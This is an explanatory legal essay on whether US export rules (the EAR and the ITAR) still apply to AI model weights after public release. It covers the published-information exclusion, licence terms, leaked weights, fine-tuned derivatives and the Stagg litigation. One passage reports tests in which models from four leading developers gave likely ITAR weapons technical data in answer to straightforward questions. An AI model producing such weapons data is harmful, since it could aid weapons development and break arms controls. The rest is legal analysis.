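# Whether export control law can reach model weights once they are publicly released

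## What are model weights, and how does export control law work?

Export control law restricts the sending of goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries, usually for national security or foreign policy reasons. In the United States it covers files and conversations as well as physical goods, so emailing a machine's design can require a licence, just as shipping the machine can. The US rules exclude most information that is already public. This matters for artificial intelligence because some developers post the numbers that make up their models, called weights, on websites where anyone can download them. Whether export control law can still reach the weights afterwards depends partly on the regulations and partly on the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

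### What a weights file is

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of connected nodes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of those connections. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well, and the result is a long list of numbers. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. To run it, a user also needs the architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which is often a short program and a settings file. Together, the weights and architecture make up the entire functioning model.

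Model weights differ from source code. Programmers write source code, other programmers can read it, and a compiler turns it into object code, which a machine executes. Nobody writes weights, and a person who opens a weights file sees a long list of decimals and cannot tell from them what the model will do. The file also does nothing until a separate program loads it. These differences affect both the free-speech argument and how the export rules apply.

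Most users of a commercial model never hold its weights. The developer keeps them on its own servers, and users send prompts and receive answers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use the model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on the weights alone would not affect ordinary API users, because the weights never leave the company. For years the Commerce Department treated remote use of software in much the same way. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The department departed from that position in a June 2026 order to the AI company Anthropic.

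A company that hosts its model can refuse a customer, watch for abuse or switch the service off, but it gives up those powers when it posts the weights. Every download is a complete working copy, which the recipient can keep offline, alter through further training (fine-tuning) and upload again elsewhere. These copies remain even if the developer deletes the original page. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. They add that the developer can no longer observe how people use the model or trace misuse to its source.

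Someone who has the file may still be unable to use it. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune. These requirements keep casual users out but are much less of an obstacle to a foreign government or a well-funded laboratory, the recipients export officials have most reason to care about.

### The two regimes

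The United States splits export controls between two sets of regulations. One set, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers civilian items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, the act authorises Commerce to maintain a list of controlled items and require licences for them, and makes it responsible for investigating violations and enforcing the controls.

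The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs them under section 38 of the Arms Export Control Act. They apply to the "defense articles" and services on the US Munitions List, and to "technical data". In the government's online text of the rules, eCFR's *Technical data*, that term includes information required to design, build, operate or repair a defense article, and software directly related to one.

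An item that the State Department exclusively controls falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department administers, so the first step is to determine which department has jurisdiction. Commerce has jurisdiction over the weights of a general-purpose chatbot, but weights that a contractor trained to steer a particular missile would very likely fall under State's.

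The EAR and the ITAR differ more than they appear to. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that the two had developed separately over decades and "often use different words, or the same words differently". Both exclude public information, but the EAR use the term "published" and the ITAR use "public domain", with different conditions. They also treat nationality differently. When someone in the United States shares controlled information with a foreign colleague, the EAR look to the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the disclosure counts as an export to every country where the colleague has held citizenship or holds permanent residency.

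### The order of an EAR analysis

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* gives the sequence for determining whether someone needs a licence. The first question is whether the item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within the regulations' reach. The starting scope covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. It also covers some foreign-made items, either because they contain enough controlled US content (usually more than 25 per cent by value, or 10 per cent for a few heavily restricted countries) or because they were made directly with specified US technology. Unpublished weights that a company trained in California are therefore subject to the EAR, and so is a copy of them in Paris. A Chinese company's unpublished weights become subject to the EAR if the company keeps them on a rented server in Virginia.

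The EAR excludes published information and software, the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, and the contents of open patents.

If the item is still subject to the EAR, the exporter classifies it. Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the broad category, and the letter after it gives the type of item. In 4E091, for example, 4 stands for computers and E for technology, and the full entry covered the weights of certain advanced AI models. BIS created this entry in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Items that are subject to the EAR but match no entry fall into a residual class, EAR99. With 4E091 gone, the unpublished weights of a general-purpose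 model would ordinarily be in that class.

If the item has an ECCN, the exporter next checks the item's stated reasons for control against the destination on a chart of countries. An "X" where the reason and the country meet means the export needs a licence, unless one of the regulations' standing exceptions applies. The chart does not apply to EAR99 items.

Restrictions based on who will receive an item and what for can apply to anything subject to the EAR, however ordinary. BIS restricts dealings with people under denial orders and with embargoed countries, and it restricts certain end uses, including some military-intelligence work. Under some of these restrictions, BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement for a named item or transaction without public rulemaking. A developer that wants to send unpublished EAR99 weights to a commercial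 partner in Germany will therefore usually need no licence, but might need one if the partner is working for a military-intelligence service on BIS's list of concern.

The first question is whether the item is subject to the EAR at all. In the official flow chart, which Howard University reproduces as *Export Controls Decision Tree* (2026), an exporter who answers "no" is directed to "Exit the EAR" and need not classify the item or consult the country chart. The is-informed power does not remove this limit, since the provision that BIS invoked against Anthropic in 2026 extends, on Mayer Brown's reading, to items "subject to the EAR". If published weights are outside the regulations, officials cannot apply the EAR's product controls to them, even if they find the weights dangerous.

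The exclusion for publicly available technology has an exception. BIS instructs US persons who deal in such technology to also check General Prohibition Seven, which bars them from supporting the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and from supporting certain military-intelligence activities. This rule covers what a person does, so it can still apply when the file involved is publicly available.

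The exclusion is also, at least in form, a limit that BIS set for itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* states that this part of the rules sets out how much of its authority the agency has used, not how much Congress granted. A finding that weights are outside the EAR today therefore does not settle whether BIS could amend the rules to cover them.

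### What counts as an export

The first legal meaning of "export" is the everyday one of sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. An engineer in San Francisco who copies unpublished weights to a server in Dublin has exported them. The transfer is not an export, however, if the engineer encrypts the file from end to end to the standard BIS specifies and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

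A *reexport* is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. If the Dublin office forwards the weights to Singapore, US law still applies to that transmission, even though it neither starts nor ends in the United States.

Under the EAR, a *release* happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. An employee in the Dublin office who opens the weights file for a visiting Brazilian researcher and goes through its contents with her has probably released technology to her. A glimpse or the mere possibility of access is not enough. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review, cites BIS's 2016 explanation that neither reveals the underlying technology.

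A *deemed export* is a release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the disclosure as an export to that person's country, even though nothing crosses a border. In the standard example, an AI company gives a copy of its unpublished weights to an employee in California who is a French citizen on a work visa. The company has then made a deemed export to France. If the employee were a U.S. lawful permanent resident, she would not count as a foreign person and there would be no export.

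The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but expressly excludes object code. Giving weights to the French engineer is therefore an export if they are technology, but not if they are closer to object code, which machines run and people cannot read. Rozenshtein regards the weights as "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard Law Review essay concludes that access to them is "probably" a technology release. BIS also treated weights as technology when it gave its short-lived entry the letter E. That is good evidence of how officials think about weights, though no court has had to decide the point.

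### Before, during and after release

AI developers also use "release" to mean making a model available to others. For an open-weight model, this means posting the weights for public download, and the legal position differs before and after they are posted.

Before release, model weights are a private file subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Every transfer abroad is an export, and a licence requirement can work because one company controls the copies.

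*The act of release* is the upload itself. A public website can be read in nearly every country, so a government that wanted to stop the weights from spreading would have to forbid the upload or require permission for it. At this point, the developer is still the only party the government needs to deal with.

After release, strangers, many of them abroad, have their own copies of the weights. An order to the developer can take down one download page and stop the developer from helping new users, but it does not reach copies that people already have. Any wider control would have to apply to people who had no part in the decision to release the weights, such as the operators of websites that host copies and the users who pass them on.

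These stages apply to each file separately. If a company has posted one version of a model and kept the next one private, only the first has been released. If a business downloads public weights, fine-tunes them and keeps the result private, the altered file is a new, unpublished one.

### The First Amendment terms

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. It binds agencies such as BIS as well as Congress, and a court can strike down a regulation that violates it. The Harvard Law Review essay broadly treats the EAR's exclusion for published material as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations. If BIS narrowed the exclusion, challengers would raise those values in court.

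A *prior restraint* is a rule or order that forbids expression in advance or requires the speaker to get permission first. US courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment after the fact, because the public never hears the restrained speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying such an order. Permission schemes must also meet procedural requirements. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Court required a quick decision by the censor and prompt review by a judge. A requirement to get an export licence before posting a file looks much like such a scheme, provided that the file is expression.

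The other two terms describe how closely a court examines a law that burdens speech. Under *strict scrutiny*, the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored to that interest, and uses the least restrictive means available. Courts apply this test to most laws that single out speech for what it communicates, and the government usually loses. The government often wins under *intermediate scrutiny*, which applies to laws that burden speech while aiming at something else. In the leading case, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest. It did so because the ban on destroying draft cards served a substantial interest in running the draft, that interest was unrelated to suppressing his message, and the ban restricted expression no more than necessary.

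How strictly a court reviews a licensing rule for weights therefore depends largely on how the judge characterises the rule and the act of posting weights. A judge who sees the rule as aimed at what a file communicates will apply strict scrutiny, and one who sees it as aimed at what the file can do when a computer runs it will probably apply the intermediate test. A judge who thinks that posting weights is not expression will ask only whether the rule has a rational basis, which almost any national-security rule does.

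## Does the exclusion for published information cover released weights?

Weights that anyone can download and pass on are almost certainly outside the EAR. Section 734.3(b)(3) excludes information and software that "are published, as described in § 734.7", as quoted in Sivakumar's *Publication is not a Panacea*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published once someone has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

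The exclusion lists as examples subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences, public dissemination in any form, and manuscripts intended for publication. Public dissemination expressly includes posting on websites open to the public, and an ordinary download page for weights is such a site. The list is introduced by "such as", so other routes can also qualify. Certain encryption software and certain files for making guns remain subject to the EAR even after publication, but neither exception covers the weights of a general-purpose model.

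Sivakumar, a law clerk, accepts that the EAR generally exclude published open-source software, but warns that "Publication on its own is never sufficient" to escape export controls. That warning is too strong for the EAR, since the support for it comes mainly from the ITAR and the special rules on encryption.

The exclusion's requirement that information be "unclassified" will rarely rule out model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the word means not classified under Executive Order 13526, which governs official secrets. The order covers information the government owns, produces or controls, so it would not normally cover a company's own chatbot, though it might cover a model that a contractor trained on secret intelligence reports.

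### Technology, software or neither

The exclusion applies to "technology" and "software", and weights do not fit neatly into either.

Technology, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) defined it, is information "necessary" for developing, producing, using, operating or repairing an item, in any form. Software can be an "item", so the argument for weights is simple enough: the model is a program, and the weights are information that nobody can operate it without. Mayer Brown raises two difficulties. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it did not identify the items for which those models were supposedly necessary. The firm also notes that the word "models" in the EAR's definition of technology dates back to at least 1996, so its presence there is poor evidence that anyone meant neural networks. (Mayer Brown gives the EAR's test as "required" where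 BIS has "necessary". BIS considered that change in 2016 and turned it down, because "required" has a narrower meaning reserved for certain listed technology.)

Under the EAR, software means one or more programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. A weights file contains numbers rather than instructions, but the program multiplies its inputs by those numbers at every step, so one could call them part of the program, as a tax table is part of a tax calculator. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) separated the two, describing AI models as "software programs" and weights as "numerical parameters", which fits the bureau's decision to list weights as technology. On that distinction, the usual download contains some software (the code that loads and runs the model) and a much larger file of technology.

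In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a note confirming that information that is not "technology" is outside the EAR. If weights are neither "technology" nor "software", they would therefore be free of the regulations before release as well as after it. That is a strong reason to expect BIS to resist the argument that weights are neither.

Under any of these answers, a file that is already public is outside the EAR. Only the label "commodity", the EAR's word for physical goods, would change this, because § 734.7 does not cover commodities. A file is hard to describe as a physical good, but the hardware that stores it is one. If someone ships a server with public weights on its drives to Shanghai, the weights' public status does not exclude the server or its chips from the EAR.

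### What has to reach the public

The exclusion applies only if the weights themselves are available to the public. Public access to a service that runs them is not enough, since a closed model can have a huge audience in which no one has a copy to pass on. Anthropic never posted the weights of Fable 5, so § 734.7 helps the company less than the Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order suggests when it calls the section a "plausible out" and describes it as an exception for widely disseminated software.

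The argument has some force against Commerce's theory that answering a foreigner's prompt "releases" the model's technology to that person. If it does, a company that answers prompts from anyone who signs up has arguably released the technology to the public. If not, Commerce had no release to control. Either way, a weights file that never left the company remains unpublished.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not set a minimum audience for information to count as published. In the 2016 rulemaking, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because a site might be obscure and the definition did not specify how long a posting had to last. Another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS kept the provision and confirmed that anything meeting the definition is outside the Export Administration Regulations. A model with forty downloads on a little-known site can therefore count as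 published.

The exclusion does, however, require some minimum level of public availability. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, a doctoral thesis does not count as published if it is held somewhere in a university but is not readily available in the library. An unlisted link that a developer emails to a few partners looks much more like that thesis than like a public website, even if a stranger who guessed the address could open it.

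### Licence terms and download gates

The easy case is a release under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence that Microsoft used for the weights of its Phi-4 model. Anyone may use, copy, alter, redistribute or sell the file, provided that copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. This condition does not prevent anyone from passing the file on, so weights released under the licence on an open page meet every part of the test.

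Whether weights released under a custom licence count as published depends on the licence's terms. Weights released under Meta's Llama licences probably do. These licences prohibit certain uses and require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, but they let other users redistribute the weights if they include the licence. Section 734.7 concerns restrictions on dissemination rather than use, and someone who may not use a model to design weapons may still give another person a copy. An official could argue that the 700-million-user rule restricts who may receive the weights, but it affects only a handful of companies, and they can download the file as easily as anyone else.

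A licence that forbids redistribution is a much harder case. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said that copyright is not a "restriction" for this purpose, which makes sense because a novel is published even though its buyers may not print copies. A developer could argue that a ban on redistribution merely reserves the same right. But a non-disclosure agreement also contains a contractual promise not to pass something on, and "restrictions upon its further dissemination" describes such a promise very well.

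The copyright argument is weaker for weights than for a novel. It is unsettled whether US copyright protects weights at all, because a training process sets the numbers and no human author chooses them. If it doesn't, a ban on redistributing them rests on contract alone, and BIS's answer about copyright does not help the developer. The developer's best reply is that BIS lists open subscriptions as a form of publication, and commercial databases often forbid subscribers from passing articles on. That is a decent argument, but a developer who bans redistribution cannot count on the exclusion.

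Click-through gates are less of an obstacle to the exclusion. If a page asks for a name and a click on "I agree", and everyone who clicks gets the file, the public can still get it. BIS says that a library with access controls for physical security is open to the public, and a form that excludes nobody seems no more restrictive.

Charging for the download does not necessarily matter either, although it once did. In older guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered a consultancy whose technical handbooks cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000. The handbooks remained subject to the EAR because their price exceeded the cost of reproduction and distribution. The current definition has no such limit on the price of subscriptions, which need only be open to any individual who wants to "obtain or purchase" the information. BIS's current guidance still has a cost-related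 limit on fees for open conferences and factory tours.

Weights behind an approval gate, where the developer decides who gets the file, less clearly count as published. BIS treats a conference as "open" even if attendance is by invitation, as long as all technically qualified members of the public are eligible and the organisers choose among them by competence, experience or responsibility. A developer that gives the weights to every qualified applicant could claim the same treatment. However, BIS requires an open conference to let people take notes, so the comparison is weaker if approved users may not keep or share the weights. BIS also says a factory tour counts as publication only if it is open to everyone, "including your competitors", and a developer that screens out rival laboratories would fail that test.

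The result also depends on whether the terms let approved users repost the weights. If they do, the question is settled as soon as one user puts a copy on an open website, because the file is then available to everyone.

The definition does not specify which public must have access, so it is unclear whether weights count as published when the download is closed to some countries. Suppose a developer blocks internet addresses in China but attaches an MIT licence. The block stops some people from getting the file directly, but anyone elsewhere may lawfully send it to them. Because nothing restricts *further* dissemination, the developer has a good case that the file is published. However, BIS describes public dissemination as "unlimited distribution", and a download that excludes 1.4 billion people is limited in some sense. The developer's position is much worse if the licence itself forbids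 passing the weights to anyone in China, because that plainly restricts further dissemination.

The exclusion creates a perverse incentive, because developers can free weights from the EAR by posting them for everyone but may leave them subject to it if they try to keep them from a rival state.

### Leaked and deleted weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers case by case under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted the weights as a torrent, a file that users download from one another's computers. Copies spread quickly, so the public could get the weights even though Meta had not published them.

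In 2016, a commenter observed that the definition did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed, adding only that other laws and regulations deal with such cases. The reply can be read in two ways. A leaked file that anyone can download might count as published, since the definition does not require the owner's consent. Or it might remain subject to the Export Administration Regulations, since BIS agreed that the definition does not address leaks.

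Older guidance leaned towards requiring consent. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered uploads to electronic bulletin boards, which were early download sites, it assumed that the person uploading was the "owner or originator" of the information. The present definition has no such condition. BIS also explains that patents are outside the EAR because anyone can get the information from the public record and spread it further, so controls cannot restrict access. People can get and spread weights leaked by torrent in the same way, so this reasoning favours treating leaks as published.

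On balance, the better reading is that a widely available leak counts as published. Meta's licence terms do not change this, because strangers who downloaded the torrent never agreed to them, and Meta's remaining claim was copyright, which BIS does not count as a restriction. A judge might still be reluctant to rule that a thief can remove an item from export control by stealing it and distributing it widely.

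The leaker's liability is a separate matter. BIS wrote in 2016 that when someone hacks a database, or uses a password to take technology from it, the person who caused the release is responsible, not the unwitting victim. If the technology needed a licence, the leaker may have broken the law even though later downloaders are handling a public file. This mattered little in LLaMA's case, because no control-list entry covered weights in 2023 and most transfers would have needed no licence.

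If a developer posts weights and later deletes them, the tense of the definition suggests that they still count as published. The definition applies when technology "has been made available" and doesn't require it to stay available. BIS likewise treats information that speakers *have released* at an open conference as outside the EAR, even after the conference ends. BIS also did not change the definition after the commenter complained that it set no duration.

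One answer from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might seem to point the other way, but it is about results the public has never had. BIS says that if researchers decide not to publish certain results, the decision does not affect past exports but may mean that future ones need an export licence. Weights that thousands of people downloaded before the deletion are in a different position, particularly where the weights' licence allows those people to repost them. The doubtful case is a mistaken upload that the developer removes within minutes, before anyone has downloaded it. The file was on a public site, so it fits the words of the definition, but it is hard to call it published when nobody outside the company has a copy.

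### The first upload

The same tense also causes a problem during the first upload, when the weights have not yet been made available to the public. Read literally, the definition leaves them subject to the EAR during the upload, so any licence requirement would apply to the act of publishing them.

A supplement to part 734 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) used to contain questions and answers, including one on whether a researcher could send a foreign journal a paper about technology that needed a licence for every country except Canada. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that no licence was necessary, because the EAR do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question".

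The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the supplement in 2016. Thirty commenters objected, and some argued that the answers were legally binding as part of the regulations and would be easier to change on a website. BIS replied that no commenter had identified a substantive provision missing from the rest of the regulations, and promised to put all the supplement's content into online FAQs.

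The Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQs, which took effect with the new rule on 1 September 2016, repeat the researcher's question and the same answer, including the words about the transaction in question. They add that the answer does not depend on where the person works or did the research, so it is not limited to universities. The guidance survived the revision, but it is now advice on an agency website rather than part of the regulations. BIS could withdraw it without the notice and comment that amending a regulation normally requires, although it would struggle to punish a developer who had relied on the answer while it was still posted.

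The answer appears to cover a weights file as well as a journal article, because BIS wrote it about "technology" and has treated weights as technology. If a court decided that weights were software, the developer would need to extend the answer slightly, but § 734.7 treats technology and software alike, and there is no obvious reason to distinguish them here. Another exchange from 2016 supports the developer. A commenter complained that the definition "suggests that releasing (publishing) technology" subject to the EAR takes it out of the EAR. BIS did not deny this, and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the regulations.

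So a first upload straight to a public page probably needs no licence under the EAR. Transfers before that upload are more likely to need one. Developers sometimes give cloud companies an early copy so that they can offer the model on launch day. If one of those companies is in Singapore, the developer has exported unpublished weights, because a private transfer does not make them public. Section 734.7 protects some transfers made before publication, and the materials it covers include computer-readable datasets and algorithms. But the recipients it lists are co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers and researchers doing fundamental research, and a cloud company preparing a commercial service is none of these. The same problem arises if a developer uploads the weights to a private folder on a foreign server, planning to open it to the public the following week.

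### Private versions of public models

If a company fine-tunes public weights and keeps the result private, the fine-tuned weights remain unpublished even though the originals are public.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with a similar issue for physical products. Modifying an item's design creates a new item, and technology for the modified design belongs to the new item. In BIS's example, a company adapts a civil aircraft switch to work in a military aircraft. Technology common to both switches keeps its original, less strict classification. Only the additional technology needed to turn the civil switch into the military one falls under the stricter entry.

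Some fine-tuned models divide just as cleanly into public and private parts. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that takes little computing power, the developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small separate file of adjustments, which stays private while the base model stays public. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces no separate file of adjustments, but anyone with both the original and the altered weights can subtract one from the other to find the private part. In either case, sending the fine-tuned model abroad is an export of something unpublished.

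Purely mechanical conversions are harder to classify. Users often "quantize" public weights, which means rounding the numbers so that the file takes up less memory. In the old supplement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated compiled machine code as publicly available if its source code was publicly available. Quantizing with a standard tool resembles compiling, since anyone with the public file can produce much the same result. Fine-tuning on a company's private data is different because outsiders can't reproduce the result without that data. BIS did not include the answer about compiled code in its September 2016 FAQs on published information, so that answer's current standing is less certain than that of the answer about first publication.

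BIS briefly controlled model weights in 2025. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) reports that the control list entry left out models derived from open-weight ones unless the additional training passed a threshold, which was never lower than 2.5 × 10²⁵ mathematical operations. The article attributes the treatment of both the open models and their derivatives to the exclusion for published items, but that exclusion explains only the treatment of the open models. A private derivative below the threshold was still subject to the EAR, and BIS had chosen not to list it.

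### How firm the conclusion is

No court has decided whether posted weights are "published" under § 734.7, but a permissively licensed file on an open website clearly is. The definition lists internet posting as an example. BIS has written express exceptions to keep some kinds of published files under control, such as those for encryption and guns, but it has written none for weights. Its 2025 control also excluded published weights because, as the National Law Review article explains, published items are not subject to the EAR.

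The legal basis for the first upload is a little weaker, since it depends on an FAQ. No court or public BIS ruling has settled how the exclusion applies when a release bans redistribution, requires discretionary approval or blocks certain countries, or when weights are leaked or quickly deleted. The lawsuit that an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, filed in June 2026 may not help much, because it concerns access to a model whose weights Anthropic never posted. A developer unsure whether a release qualifies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but has little reason to while unpublished general-purpose weights need no licence for most destinations.

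That could change quickly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place advanced models in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that have no permanent entry yet. A developer whose licence forbids redistribution, or whose download page turns some applicants away, would then need to know whether its weights count as published.

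## How does the public-domain exclusion for military items differ?

Posting weights on an open website takes them out of the EAR, but it does not by itself take them out of the ITAR. The ITAR's "public domain" exclusion, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* (2022), § 120.34, covers information that is published and generally available to the public through one of eight channels. Seven of these are bookstores and newsstands, open subscriptions, second-class post, public libraries, patents, unlimited distribution at an open conference in the United States, and fundamental research at an accredited American university, none of which is a website.

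The remaining channel, § 120.34(a)(7), covers public release in any form, which would include a download page, but only after the responsible US government department or agency has approved it.

The ITAR list is exhaustive, whereas the EAR's list only gives examples. A federal appeals court in 1993 and a New York trial court in 2019 both read the ITAR list this way. Sivakumar's warning that publication alone is never sufficient is therefore close to right for military items, although it overstates what the EAR requires.

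The wording also differs, in that the EAR exclude published "technology" and "software", while § 120.34 mentions only "information". An official could argue that weights are software and so can never be in the public domain. The argument is not strong, because the ITAR treat military software as a kind of technical data and exclude public-domain information from that whole category.

### When weights count as military

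All this matters only for weights that fall under the ITAR, and most do not. Under § 120.33, as eCFR reproduces it, software must be "directly related" to a defense article to count as technical data, while other information must be "required" for work on one. The definition also covers inventions under a government secrecy order and classified information about military items. An ITAR exclusion would be little help to someone who posted classified weights, because a leak does not declassify a file and other laws punish spreading official secrets.

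According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, "required" on the control lists that many countries share covers only technology needed for a controlled item to reach its controlled performance or functions. The State Department proposed a similar definition for the ITAR in 2015 and gave the example of a bomber, where the required data would be the data specific to making an aircraft a bomber. SIPRI thinks basic machine-learning algorithms would rarely meet such a test because they have so many other uses. A model is easier to classify when an arms producer has built a special dataset for it.

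Suppose a contractor downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on unpublished guidance settings and flight-test records for an anti-ship missile, so that engineers can ask it why a test shot missed. The records are technical data, and the contractor made the new weights to help people develop and repair the missile. The new weights are almost certainly also technical data, whether they are called software or information. If the model can reproduce the guidance settings, anyone with the file can get the settings from it. The original model stays public, and the ITAR reach only what the contractor added.

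Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* offers a looser test, under which weights may be controlled if they "reflect controlled system characteristics or operational capabilities". The missile model would meet this test, but so might many models not built for weapons. The quoted phrase does not appear in § 120.33.

A general-purpose chatbot that a company trained on web text and sells for writing emails and code has probably picked up some weapons engineering. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading US developers. The testers asked straightforward questions without trying to trick the models, and every model produced likely ITAR technical data for at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the tests do not show that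 the material works.

Commerce probably keeps jurisdiction over the chatbot's weights. The State Department could plausibly argue that the weights are technical data because they can produce it, just as a compressed folder of blueprints is technical data before anyone unpacks it. But the weights are neither required for any particular weapon nor directly related to one, and § 120.33 excludes general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in universities. Just Security's theory treats the company that runs a model as the exporter of what the model produces, so it does not easily apply to open weights, which users run themselves.

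A general model that can reproduce a controlled drawing from its training data is a difficult case. Only a tiny part of the weights file would be technical data, but the developer could not easily remove that part. A developer who suspects that a model contains such data can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a formal ruling on whether an item falls under the ITAR.

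### The 2015 proposal

In June 2015 the State and Commerce departments published companion proposals to bring their definitions closer together. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) described the eight-channel list as "unnecessarily limiting in scope". It proposed a general test much like the EAR's and included public websites among its examples.

That would have loosened the rules considerably, but a new paragraph (b) would have excluded technical data from the public domain if someone had made it public without authorisation. The authorisation had to come from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the Defense Department's Office of Security Review, the relevant contracting authority or another official with the power to give it. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not include this condition in its companion proposal for the EAR.

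The State Department maintained that the requirement was "not new" and only made an existing rule more explicit. It also argued that posting technical data online was already an export because foreigners can read the internet, and that a person who posted without authorisation would break the rules even without knowing that a foreigner would read the data.

The department received about 12,787 comments, according to the January 2016 ruling in *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State*. On Export Law Blog, the export lawyer Clif Burns objected that someone who wants to repost a picture of a fighter jet found online cannot know whether an official approved the original posting, and probably cannot even tell which officials had the power to approve it. The proposal also had no cut-off date, so defence companies would have had to worry about everything they had ever put on their websites. Burns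 added that the directorate had previously refused to treat pictures on the internet as public domain, because the list did not mention the internet.

Burns expected the new definition to take effect, but the State Department never adopted it. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) adopted definitions of "export" and related terms from the package but kept the old list of channels. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) then reorganised the definitions, so older court opinions cite §§ 120.10 and 120.11 for what are now §§ 120.33 and 120.34. Paragraph (b) of § 120.34 now reads only "Reserved".

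If the State Department was right that the existing rules already required approval, dropping the proposal did not remove that requirement.

### The *Stagg* litigation

Stagg P.C., an export-control law firm, sued over this approval requirement in 2015, arguing that it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The firm wanted to give talks and publish teaching materials containing technical data that was already in bookstores and libraries but that no official had cleared. It planned to combine and modify some of that data, and it expected foreigners to see the results. In its later petition to the Supreme Court, Stagg P.C. (2017) also argued that the State Department had repealed an earlier pre-publication licensing rule.

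The firm lost at first. It asked the court to suspend all approval requirements for making privately generated, unclassified information public, but would not disclose what it wanted to publish. The trial judge, Shira Scheindlin, said she had to assume the worst, such as leaked data on highly sensitive weapons, and denied the request in January 2016. An appeals court upheld her decision that December, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

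The State Department's position shifted during the case. At the 2016 appeal hearing, its lawyer would not rule out action against people who republished material that had become public without authorisation. The department later posted guidance that anyone may republish information from printed books, newspapers and journals that the public can buy or borrow. But in court it maintained that material found only on the internet was not in the public domain.

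Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who took over the case, ruled for the government in 2019 but rejected much of its reading of the rules. She found no approval requirement in the definition of public domain, apart from the one in the general channel. She also refused to limit "libraries" to buildings with printed books, citing the Digital Public Library of America as an online collection that could qualify. But she would not treat the whole internet as a library, since almost anyone can post there and nobody reviews what goes up. She held that uploading controlled technical data to the public internet is an export.

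The appeals court issued its final decision in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* in December 2020. Leval (2020) wrote for the court that information available through a listed channel, such as a bookstore or library, is in the public domain whether or not the government approved its release. The State Department's contrary 2015 statement "has no effect" because an agency cannot reinterpret a rule that is already clear.

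Leval also dealt with the firm's plan to combine and modify the material. Combining public-domain items does not by itself bring them back under control, nor does changing the typeface or leaving out irrelevant text. But changing the technical content of data about a defense article produces something new that needs a licence. The court did not decide whether an expert who combines public data to apply it to a weapon creates new technical data, as the government contended.

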